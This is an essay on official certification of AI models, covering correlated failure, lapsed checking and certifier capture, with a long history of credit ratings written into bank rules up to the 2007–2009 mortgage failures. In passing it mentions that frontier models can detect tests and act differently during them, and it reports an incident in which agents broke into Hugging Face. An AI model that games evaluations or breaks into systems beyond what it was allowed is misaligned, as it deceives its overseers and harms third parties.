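# Official certification of AI models: mechanistic reliance, correlated failure and capture

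## What official certification does, and three ways it can fail

Certification is a statement by a certifier, a body other than a product's maker or user, that the product meets a stated standard. Some certifiers are government offices, such as the aviation authority that approves a new type of aircraft before airlines may fly it. Others are private, such as a credit rating agency that grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, an accounting firm that signs off a company's books for its shareholders, or a laboratory that tests a kettle before it goes on sale. Certification becomes official when a government issues the certificate itself, chooses who may issue it, or gives it some legal effect.

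Governments have begun to extend official certification to artificial intelligence. The certificate may cover an AI model, a product that contains one, or the whole company behind it. The people who rely on it are mostly deployers, organizations that use a model in their own product or work, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool or a bank that screens loan applications. A different company, the developer, usually makes the model, and the deployer often knows little about how it was made.

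### Why buyers want a certificate

Most deployers cannot see the information they would need to judge a model's safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It notes that many details bearing on safety are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret. An auditor bound to secrecy can examine this material on everyone else's behalf. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI models and would gain from the proposal, but deployers' lack of access is not in serious dispute.

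Certification can also save money. Suppose a hundred deployers each have $20,000 to spend on testing the same model. Separately, they would spend $2 million on a hundred shallow tests that mostly check the same things. A certifier could run one test fifty times as deep for $1 million, saving the group half its money. Serious investigations cost more than an ordinary deployer would ever pay. METR, an independent evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models to investigate a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the California State Senate's site.

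Careful developers have their own reason to want certificates. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing, they discount every seller's claims equally, so a firm that spent money on safety cannot charge for it. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likelier to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The sample is small and consists of investors rather than deployers, but the results fit the general picture of people who care about a quality they cannot measure.

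All of this assumes that the certifier's one test is a good one, but a certifier may not know what to look for even if it has more money than any deployer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that the most capable models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently during it.

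### Four legal weights

A certificate's consequences depend heavily on what the law attaches to it. It may only provide information, which a buyer can use, discount or ignore without objection from a court or regulator. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework as the only generally recognized one for AI, and as entirely voluntary. A certificate that a company follows that framework would not, by itself, bind anyone.

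A certificate can also serve as evidence in court. If someone injured by an AI system sues the deployer, the court has to decide whether the deployer took reasonable care, and the law has not yet settled what that means for AI. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help deployers show that they relied on a recognized independent assessment. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes machine-readable certificates for high-risk uses, goes further and calls a certified deployment "documentary proof" that someone measured the risks and verified the controls. A certificate used only as evidence does not decide the case, because the injured person can bring other experts and the court can conclude that the certifier did poor work.

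A presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof, so authorities treat a certified product as meeting the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. EU product law gives this benefit, called the presumption of conformity, to products that follow officially cited standards. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of California's SB 813 would have done something similar in injury suits. The court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to rebut that. The official summary of the version that became law no longer mentions the presumption.

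A certificate carries the most weight when nobody may sell or use the product without it, as with aircraft approval. The MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress, would likewise require approval before advanced AI models are released (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

As a certificate gains legal weight, a deployer loses more by disagreeing with the certifier. A deployer who distrusts an information-only certificate can ignore it without loss. If certification is a condition of use, a deployer who has tested an uncertified model and found it excellent still may not use it, so the money spent on the test was wasted. Legal weight also changes why developers want certificates. Buyers take a purely informative certificate seriously only if the certifier has a record of being right, but a developer who needs one to sell at all will want it from any certifier the law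 accepts, respected or not. Regulators call it hard-wiring when a law or rule gives a private certifier's verdict legal effect by itself.

### Registries of models and registries of auditors

Governments also keep official lists, and the word "registry" covers two different things. One is a list of AI models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national one for the most capable systems. Before releasing a model, developers would report details such as its size, training data, security measures and test results. The paper's precedents come from other industries. For example, chemical suppliers in the EU must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

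An entry in their registry would mostly be a government record of what the developer reported, not a certificate. The proposal expressly leaves out licensing and mandatory standards. But it would also require companies that use these models to verify that the models are registered. This requirement makes registration begin to work like approval, because a purchasing officer who has to confirm that a model is registered may easily come to think that somebody has examined it. That would be true of China's official list of generative AI models, which contains only those that passed a government review.

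A registry of auditors lists the people and firms allowed to audit models, and contains no findings about the models themselves. California has chosen this form. From 2029, its AB 1405 will bar unregistered persons from conducting certain AI audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A registry gives the state power over auditors, since a firm that loses its registration loses that business. It also limits how many firms can give an opinion, and if only two or three qualify, everyone who relies on their audits is exposed to the same blind spots.

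### Three pathways to failure

Most certification failures, such as those caused by a careless inspector, do limited damage. Three are more serious because they follow from the way certification is set up. The argument for each describes a chain of cause and effect, and evidence against any step could refute it.

**Concentrated error.** Without a certificate, deployers judge a product separately and make different mistakes. If they all adopt a certifier's judgment instead, a flaw the certifier misses is present in all their systems, and whatever triggers it makes them fail together, which is called correlated failure. This requires deployers to rely on the same certifier, which *AI Deployment Authorisation* presents as an advantage of its proposal. Once insurers, regulators and purchasers require its certificates, every major deployment would pass through "a single scoring and authorisation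 layer". Certification doesn't cause correlated failure if the certifier's mistake hurts only a few deployers because the others chose different products or caught the flaw themselves. It also isn't the cause if deployers were already making identical mistakes before any certifier existed.

**Lapsed checking.** A user's own investigation, or due diligence, costs money. When a certificate is available, and especially when the law accepts it, the investigation rarely changes a decision, so the user cuts it back. The staff who knew how to do it leave. Eventually the user acts on the certificate automatically. The Financial Stability Board (2010), an international body of financial authorities, called this mechanistic reliance when it described how banks and investors had used credit ratings. Nobody can then notice that a certificate is wrong or out of date.

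Outdated certificates are a particular problem with AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems of several cooperating AI agents, limits each certificate to one set of model versions and warns that a team that forgets this will wrongly rely on the certificate after its first upgrade.

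If this account is right, users should check less after the certificate appears, and their checking should fall most where the certificate carries the most legal weight. It would count against the account if users kept testing, or tested more because the certifier's report showed them where to look. If users never checked at all, the certificate cannot reduce their checking, and even a mediocre one is an improvement.

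**Capture.** A certifier depends on the companies it checks for fees, access, information and sometimes future jobs for its staff. If strict certifiers lose clients or access and lenient ones keep them, standards drift toward what the companies want, and products that should have failed get certificates. Such dependence can arise quickly even without a fee, as it did in METR's inquiry. OpenAI, whose agents METR was investigating, supplied the $400,000 worth of model access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't prove that METR softened any finding.

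Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who admit outside assessors can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and assessors. The usual reply is that reputation keeps certifiers honest. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which signed off the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. Andersen's collapse shows that a certifier can be ruined for bad work, but the threat of ruin did not stop it from signing. Better evidence against capture would be that certifiers who depend on the companies they check are as strict as independent ones, or that their mistakes help and harm their clients about equally.

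### Scattered error and shared error

The danger of concentrated error is easy to overstate. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and a hundred deployers considering it each test it independently, with a 5% chance of missing the flaw. On average, five of them end up exposed. The chance that all hundred do is 0.05^100, or about 1 in 10^130.

If one certifier tests the model, with a 2% chance of missing the flaw, and everyone relies on the result, the average number exposed falls from five to two. But there is a 98% chance that no one is exposed and a 2% chance that all hundred are.

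| Who tests the model | Average number exposed | Chance that none are exposed | Chance that all hundred are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployer separately | 5 | 0.6% | practically zero |
| One certifier alone | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| One certifier, then each deployer | 0.1 | 98% | practically zero |
| Nobody | 100 | 0% | 100% |

The certifier has lowered the average number of exposed deployers but raised the chance that they all fail at once. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a simultaneous failure does. If the harm from one exposed deployer is 1 and the harm from all hundred failing together is C, the expected harm is 5 with separate testing and 0.02 × C with certification, so certification is better when C is below 250. In general, with N deployers who each miss the flaw with probability p and a certifier who misses it with probability q, certification is better when C <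 Np/q.

If the harms simply add up, C is 100 and certification is clearly better. This fits a flaw that makes an office assistant misread invoices, since each firm suffers its own loss and one fix from the developer repairs all of them. Certification is a bad trade when harm grows faster than the number of victims. A hospital whose system fails can send patients to its neighbor, unless the neighbor's system has failed too. Attackers also worsen the odds, because they will search much longer for a flaw that opens a hundred targets than for one that opens a single target. The 2% can then no longer be treated as ordinary bad luck.

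Banking has a similar problem. Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and their colleagues built a model of bank failures in which making individual banks safer could make the whole system more dangerous, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011). Their paper, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, attributes this to diversification. A bank that spreads its investments is less likely to fail, but when many banks spread theirs in the same way, they become more likely to fail together.

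The other two pathways also affect the calculation. The third row of the table shows that the worst case almost disappears if deployers keep testing after certification, so a shared verdict is most dangerous when they have stopped. Capture raises q, the certifier's miss rate. If q rises from 2% to 5%, the break-even value of C drops from 250 to 100, and certification no longer does better than separate testing even where harms simply add up.

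The weakest assumption in the example is that the deployers' mistakes are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that a reliability figure based on independence can look reassuring with no sign that the assumption is false. Deployers who all read the same benchmark scores or sales documents will miss the same flaws even without a certifier. The more their mistakes already overlap, the less certification worsens the worst case. Where nobody tests at all, as in the last row, certification improves every figure in the table.

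### Where official AI certification stands in December 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. California has until January 2028 to set up its system for designating private verifiers. Three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models are pending in Congress.

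## Credit ratings written into bank capital rules, 1931 to 2007

Credit ratings began as opinions that investors paid to read. John Moody started publishing letter grades for railroad bonds in 1909, and an investor who disagreed with a grade could buy the bond anyway. Between 1931 and 2007, regulators gradually gave these grades legal force. By 2007, a bond's grade determined whether a bank could own it and how much capital the bank had to hold against it.

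### A concession in 1931, a ban in 1936

The first federal rule to use ratings loosened requirements on banks. Bond prices were collapsing in the summer of 1931, and a bank that recorded its bonds at market prices risked showing that it was insolvent. On 29 August the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises nationally chartered banks, wrote to his examiners. He told them not to demand write-downs on government bonds or on any bond with one of the top four grades, now usually written AAA, AA, A and BBB. *Understanding Rating Addiction* (Flandreau and Sławatyniec, 2013) quotes the letter, which he sent two weeks before the public announcement. A bank that had paid $1,000 for a bond now selling for $700 could keep recording it at $1,000 if it was rated BBB or higher, but had to write off at least part of the loss if it was rated BB.

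In February 1936 the Comptroller went much further and prohibited banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A footnote referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of these words, and in doubtful cases a bank needed the support of two manuals. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test, according to the law professor Frank Partnoy in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). Partnoy also reports that Missouri's bankers called the delegation of such judgments to private agencies "unprecedented in our history". Others warned that banks would feel safe buying any bond with a good grade, although the grades reflected only past performance.

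In a speech to California's bankers that May, Comptroller J.F.T. O'Connor replied that directors were still responsible for their banks' investments and that looking up a grade did not fulfill that duty. But his own rule had made part of their work pointless, because a bank could not buy a BB bond even if it had studied the bond and found it sound.

The bankers had warned that directors would check bonds less, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did. The effect on the bond market is clearer. Dealers soon found they could almost never sell banks bonds graded below BBB. The agencies had previously graded companies' bonds only after issue, but companies began to seek grades beforehand.

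### Why issuers began to pay

For their first six decades, the rating agencies made their money by selling manuals to investors, an arrangement the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, calls "investor pays". Between 1968 and 1970 they switched to charging the issuers, the companies and governments whose bonds they rated.

Nobody has settled why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. The economist Lawrence White has suggested several reasons. Photocopiers let investors share a manual that only one of them had bought. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 shocked the bond market and left issuers keen to reassure buyers. Bank rules also meant that issuers needed a good grade to sell to banks, so they had more to gain from a grade than readers did. If regulation was part of the cause, it must have been the regulation of the 1930s, because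 the better-known rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came several years after the switch.

The new income paid for more analysts. The leading agencies had employed only a handful, but by 1995 Standard & Poor's (S&P) had 800 and Moody's 560, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of the SEC's rule. The income also made the agencies dependent on the organizations they graded. De Bruyne's *How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable...* (2015) reports that issuers supplied up to 95% of an agency's revenue and could shop around for the highest grade.

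The agencies usually argued that they had to protect their reputations, because issuers would not pay for grades that investors had stopped trusting. This argument holds only if investors are free to ignore an agency they distrust.

### The SEC names its agencies

More than a hundred brokerage firms disappeared in the late 1960s, and some of the failures put customers' money at risk. The SEC therefore decided to tighten its net capital rule, which limits how much a brokerage firm may owe relative to its own liquid funds. In calculating those funds, the firm counts each security at its market price minus a reduction called a haircut, so a $1 million bond with a 5% haircut counts as $950,000. The SEC had to decide which securities qualified for small haircuts.

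The SEC's draft rule at the end of 1972 did not mention ratings. The idea came from established Wall Street firms, which already followed a similar practice under the New York Stock Exchange's rules. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* traces it through 151 public comment letters, 13 of which mentioned the rating agencies. Nine of those urged the SEC to use the agencies' ratings. Some SEC staff disagreed. Marc Berman, in the division writing the rule, thought market prices were a better measure. The staff had also just investigated Penn Central, whose short-term debt a division of Moody's had rated "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy. As late as September 1973, Lee Pickard, a senior official in Berman's division, said the staff were "still not certain" about using ratings.

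On 29 November 1973 the SEC nevertheless proposed basing some haircuts on the grades of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. It adopted the final rule on 26 June 1975, after raising the number of grades required from one to two. Writers often confuse these dates. Partnoy, for example, says the SEC adopted the rule in 1973, but the document he cites is the proposal.

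The final rule did not say which agencies were nationally recognized or how an agency could gain that status. The SEC named Moody's, S&P and Fitch in a March 1976 letter to the investment bank Lehman Brothers, but published no criteria until a 2006 law required them. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* found no sign that anyone at the SEC had considered the rule's effect on competition. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC recognized only ten of about 150 rating agencies.

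Other regulators found the new category convenient. Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* reports that by 1997 more than 1,000 securities regulations referred to NRSROs, and rules on banking, real estate and pensions contained another 1,200 references. A rule might now require investors to act on a Moody's rating even if they had lost faith in the company.

### What a grade was worth to a bank

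Bank capital rules put a price on the grades. Capital is mostly money from a bank's owners, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Banks like to hold little of it, because owners expect a higher return than depositors do. Under the Basel Accord, an agreement that banking regulators from the main financial centers reached in 1988, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and must hold capital equal to at least 8% of the result:

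capital = amount × risk weight × 8%

A bank with $100 million of ordinary home mortgages, weighted at 50%, therefore needed $4 million of capital.

Banks were also buying and selling mortgages through securitization, in which a bank pools loans and sells claims on the payments in slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after all the others are gone. The 1988 weights took little account of these differences in risk. In 1994, American regulators first proposed using agency grades to distinguish the tranches. They proposed it again in 1997 alongside alternatives such as a method based on historical losses, dropped several of the alternatives in 2000, and adopted the grades in November 2001, with effect from 1 January 2002. Most commenters favored the approach, according to the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital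 Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001).

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank regulators, followed in 2004 with a revised accord, Basel II, which kept the 8% minimum but changed many risk weights. The table shows how much capital a bank needed to hold against $100 million of each asset under the 2001 rule and under the simpler of Basel II's two main methods.

| What the bank holds | US weight from 2002 | Capital, $ million | Basel II weight | Capital, $ million |
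|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages, as loans | 50% | 4.0 | 35% | 2.8 |
| Tranche graded AAA or AA | 20% | 1.6 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Tranche graded A | 50% | 4.0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Tranche graded BBB | 100% | 8.0 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Tranche graded BB | 200% | 16.0 | 350% | 28.0 |

The 50% weight for mortgages and the 350% weight for BB tranches come from different rulebooks. An American bank that held $4 million against its loans would have held $16 million against the BB tranche, not $28 million, because American regulators adopted their version of Basel II only in December 2007 and required it only of the largest banks. Basel II allowed banks that used its more advanced method even lower weights, down to 7% for the safest AAA tranches, or about $0.6 million of capital.

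A bank could not cut its capital from $4 million to $1.6 million just by repackaging its own $100 million of mortgages, because somebody has to take the losses, so the securities cannot all be graded AA. Suppose the pool produces $92 million graded AA or higher, $3 million graded A, $3 million graded BBB and an ungraded bottom tranche of $2 million. FDIC's *Capital Standards* (2001), a letter from the federal deposit insurer to bank executives, explains that the 2001 rule required a dollar of capital for every dollar of such a bottom tranche. A bank that kept every tranche would need about $3.8 million, almost as much as for the loans.

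Banks saved capital by selling the lower tranches of their own pools and buying the top tranches of others, which let them hold $100 million of AA securities with $1.6 million of capital. The lower requirement made sense if the grades were right, since a tranche with others beneath it to absorb losses is safer than the whole pool. If a grade was wrong, the requirement fell just as much, both for that bank and for every other bank holding securities graded with the same mistake.

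The table also shows how correcting a rating would affect required capital. If an agency lowered a tranche from AA to BB, the holder's required capital would jump from $1.6 million to $16 million, or to $28 million under Basel II. Banks without spare capital would all have to sell at the same time. Regulators call such a forced reaction a cliff effect.

Like O'Connor in 1936, the regulators of 2001 said they wanted banks to keep using their own judgment. Their notice told banks to measure and manage securitization risks themselves, beyond meeting the capital standards. But a bank that investigated an AA tranche and decided it should be rated BB gained no regulatory advantage by acting on that conclusion. A less careful competitor could hold the same tranche with a tenth of the capital required at BB.

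### Partnoy's regulatory license

Partnoy begins his explanation of the rating agencies' success with an invented meat inspector, Upton Sinclair, Inc., named after the novelist who exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry. Shoppers would rather pay one inspector than examine every cut themselves. Upton can charge for its grades only while shoppers believe them, so the grades have to be accurate.

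Suppose the government bans the sale of meat without a Grade A seal and allows only a few approved companies, including Upton, to issue one. Approved inspectors face less competition and can charge more. They also need to satisfy the government more than the shoppers. If Upton puts its seal on meat full of fat and filler, butchers will still pay for the seal as long as Upton keeps its approval. Upton used to sell only information, but now it also sells permission to sell meat, which Partnoy calls a regulatory license.

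He argues that the history of credit ratings fits this story. The agencies became more important in the 1930s and again after the mid-1970s, just as regulators began relying on them, even though he thinks the grades had become less informative. From 1940 to 1973, the rules and the importance of ratings both changed little. He also points to investment companies that raised money on their own AAA grades, bought assets with a higher yield, and kept the difference. If grades conveyed only accurate information, lenders should not have left such an easy profit for others to take. Paul Clarke, who oversaw several of these companies for Citibank, said in 1996 that investors were "looking at the ratings without looking at the fundamentals".

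Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, took a similar view in 1995. He said that when governments use ratings as a regulatory tool, issuers pay for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. His admission carries some weight because Moody's sold such ratings.

Historians and political scientists have objected that the agencies' authority had other sources. Flandreau and Sławatyniec found 42 court cases from 1900 to 1940 that used the agencies' publications as evidence, and the number was already rising in the 1920s. In a 1922 case about whether a trustee had been prudent to buy bonds that later fell from about 98 to 70, the evidence included the A rating Moody's had given them. The 1931 letter to bank examiners did not explain what a rating was, which suggests that examiners already knew.

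This is good evidence that regulators did not create the agencies' standing from nothing. But many of the cases used the manuals only to establish facts, such as a price or a company's past earnings, which is different from giving a grade legal force. Flandreau and Sławatyniec also conclude that the courts had created a "legal license" with conflicts of interest much like those Partnoy describes. Their finding does more to show that the problem began earlier than to refute him.

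Mennillo and Sinclair raise a deeper objection in *A hard nut to crack*. They argue that the agencies' authority rests on a shared understanding of what ratings are, which regulators and investors both take for granted. People in financial markets want a common yardstick, which they would not have if every agency sold a different one. It would therefore be normal for a few agencies to dominate even without help from the law. More than 80 agencies exist worldwide, but the three largest hold over 90% of the market.

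Shared habits probably explain why regulators began using ratings, but they explain less well why reliance on ratings was stronger where the rules required it. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* mentions a British financial journalist who was baffled in 1978 that Wall Street still trusted the agencies after Penn Central, while investment firms in London put little trust in their grades. That is one journalist's impression, and London may have differed from New York in other ways. A better test would change an agency's legal status but not its grades or investors' habits.

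### The value of legal status alone

The SEC came close to running this test in February 2003, when it recognized a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) of Toronto. DBRS already graded the bonds of many American companies, and investors could read its grades before and after the decision. The decision made those grades count under rules that referred to NRSROs.

Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, used the SEC's recognition of DBRS as a natural experiment. They compared companies that DBRS rated higher than the other recognized agencies did with companies that it rated the same or lower, and measured how each group's bond yields changed after recognition. A bond's yield is the return that investors demand for holding it, so a lower yield makes borrowing cheaper. If investors had cared only about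 the information in DBRS's ratings, the SEC's decision should have made little difference to yields.

Yields moved in the direction of DBRS's opinion. They fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch (BBB+ instead of BBB, for example) by which its grade was better than the other agencies' grades. That would save a company $1.95 million a year on $500 million of debt.

Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect came mainly from favorable DBRS ratings and was larger for bonds near the boundary between BBB and BB, which many rules use as a cutoff. This pattern fits the regulatory license better than another possible explanation, that investors may have taken the SEC's decision as a sign of DBRS's competence and begun to trust its ratings more. In that case, a harsh rating should have raised a company's yield about as much as a favorable one lowered it. Several rules required an investment-grade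 rating, BBB or higher, from only one recognized agency, so a favorable rating from DBRS could make a bond eligible, but a harsh one could not disqualify a bond that already had an investment-grade rating from another recognized agency.

The study shows that investors paid for a rating's legal status separately from its information, and that the amount was large enough for a company to care which agencies the government recognized. It does not show that ratings contain no information, or that DBRS inflated its grades to win business.

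### When a high grade is worth more than a true one

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, 2013) models mathematically how such a payment affects a rating agency's work. The agency can spend money to find out which issuers are sound, or save the money and give every issuer a high grade. Investors in the model are rational and know which choice is more profitable for the agency, so the agency can't fool them.

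A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose 100 companies each need to raise $100 million by selling a bond, and no one will buy a bond without a high grade. Sixty companies are sound, and their bonds are worth $103 million each. The other forty companies' bonds are worth only $96 million each. The agency can find out which companies are sound for $0.5 million per company.

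If the agency investigates all 100 companies and gives high grades only to the 60 sound ones, investors pay $103 million for each of those 60 bonds. The agency can charge each of these issuers up to $3 million, the amount the issuer raises beyond what it needs. After spending $50 million on the investigations, the agency earns $130 million. If it investigates nobody and gives all 100 a high grade, investors pay only the average value, $100.2 million per bond. The agency can then charge each issuer only $0.2 million, for a total of $20 million. Without regulation, the agency therefore earns much more by grading honestly.

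Now suppose a capital rule makes any highly graded bond worth an extra *v* million dollars to the bank that buys it. The bank pays more for the bond, and the agency raises its fee by the same amount:

| What the agency does | Its earnings, $ million |
|---|---|
| Investigates and grades honestly | 130 + 60*v* |
| Gives everyone a high grade | 20 + 100*v* |

When *v* is more than 2.75, the second line is above the first, and the agency earns more by not investigating at all. The capital rules could make a high grade worth this much. Under the 2001 rule, a bank needed $14.4 million less capital to hold a $100 million tranche graded AA instead of BB. If capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the better grade saves $1.44 million a year, and the saving passes the threshold if the tranche lasts two years.

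In the full model, a regulatory advantage below the threshold can make ratings either more or less informative, depending partly on the mix of issuers and on how hard their bonds are to assess. With better research, the agency finds sound issuers it would otherwise have missed, each of which now pays a larger fee, but it also turns away weak issuers that would have paid for a high grade. The number of highly graded securities rises in both cases.

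The model has only one agency, and real agencies would also worry about losing customers to a more careful rival or losing the SEC's recognition. The model is useful mainly because it shows that grades can be inflated without deceiving buyers. A bank in the model can know that a high grade means nothing and still pay extra for the bond, because the grade reduces the capital it needs. The bank's depositors and the government that insures them lose, because they rely on the capital rule to keep the bank solvent.

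## The failure of mortgage ratings, 2007 to 2009

Bank capital rules had made high grades on mortgage securities valuable, and the rating agencies issued many of them. Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress created to investigate the crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that grade in 2006.

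### Making safe securities from risky bonds

Most of these grades depended on tranching. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains tranching with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims, each promising $1. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if neither bond defaults. The senior claim pays unless both default.

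If the defaults are independent, the chance of both happening is 10% × 10%, or 1%, so the bank has turned bonds with a 10% chance of default into a claim with a 1% chance. The junior claim has a 19% chance of default. Together, the owners of the two claims still expect to lose 20 cents, the same as if they held the two bonds.

If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. Between these extremes, the result depends on the default correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent bonds and 1 for bonds that always fail together. If each bond defaults with probability p,

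chance that both default = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

An agency can ignore correlation when it rates a single company's bond, but not when it rates a tranche. If it assumes a correlation of 0 when the true figure is 0.2, it understates the senior tranche's risk almost threefold, even if it estimates the risk of each underlying bond exactly.

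Larger pools turn a larger share of their claims into safe ones. With three independent bonds and three claims, the senior claim fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two-thirds of the claims are safer than the underlying bonds. Bankers could also repeat the process on the junior claims. Two junior claims from separate pools, each with a 19% chance of failing, can back a new senior claim that fails 3.6% of the time.

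A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a tranched pool of bonds or loans, and a CDO-squared is one built from tranches of other CDOs. Many CDOs held tranches of mortgage securities, which effectively made them CDO-squareds. Coval and colleagues cite Moody's figures showing that CDOs built from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

### How small errors moved the grades

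Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which corresponds to a BB grade, and a defaulted bond paid half its value. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the remaining 88%. The researchers compared the tranches' simulated failure rates with Fitch's historical default rates, and on that basis graded the senior tranche AAA and the middle one BBB.

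They next pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool in the same way. The tranches were all rated BBB, yet 94% of the new pool was rated AAA. The table shows the results of changing one assumption and keeping the others the same.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Default chance 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
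| CDO, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | below the scale | below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

If the bonds' chance of default rose from 5% to 7.5%, they would stay in the BB range, but the middle tranche of the CDO-squared would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff.

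The expected payoff of an ordinary CDO's senior tranche is much more stable than its grade. At a 10% default probability, the grade drops from AAA to A, but the expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. Investment grades differ so little in default risk that a tiny change in risk can lower a rating by several grades. In Fitch's historical record, annual default rates range from 0.02% for AAA to 0.75% for the lowest BBB grade.

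The researchers chose numbers that resembled the market in general rather than any real deal. They also treated the 40 pools as independent, although real mortgage pools often contained loans made in the same regions and years. This assumption made the CDO-squared look safer.

### One assumption about house prices

In March 2007, an associate at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what drove its ratings of subprime mortgage securities, which were backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit. Fitch said the ratings depended on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices continuing to rise by a low or middle single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. It said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% a year. In that case, the damage might reach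 securities rated AA or AAA.

All three large agencies, including Fitch, offered software based on versions of the same statistical method. They also had little history of subprime lending to work from, because it had grown from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. By mid-2007, 37,000 structured securities in the United States were rated AAA. Worldwide, about 60% of structured products were AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. An investor who bought a hundred AAA securities from different banks, backed by loans in different cities, could still depend on a single forecast of house prices.

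As house prices fell, the agencies began to correct their ratings. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone. Five hundred tranches dropped by more than ten notches, enough to take a AAA security below investment grade. In all, more than 11,000 downgrades affected AAA securities. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 AAA tranches from mortgage-related CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had underwritten in 2007 were downgraded to "junk", or below BBB.

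### Grades more generous than the model

The agencies' models were too optimistic, and their grades were often even more optimistic than the models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using information from one of the three large agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency actually graded AAA.

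Their 2009 working paper reports that 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments. In the lowest fifth, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency granted 85.3%, almost exactly what the model supported.

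Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an analyst to overrule a model, such as a manager with a strong record or an insurance policy that covers some losses, explained little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which is evidence against the idea that analysts were adding useful knowledge.

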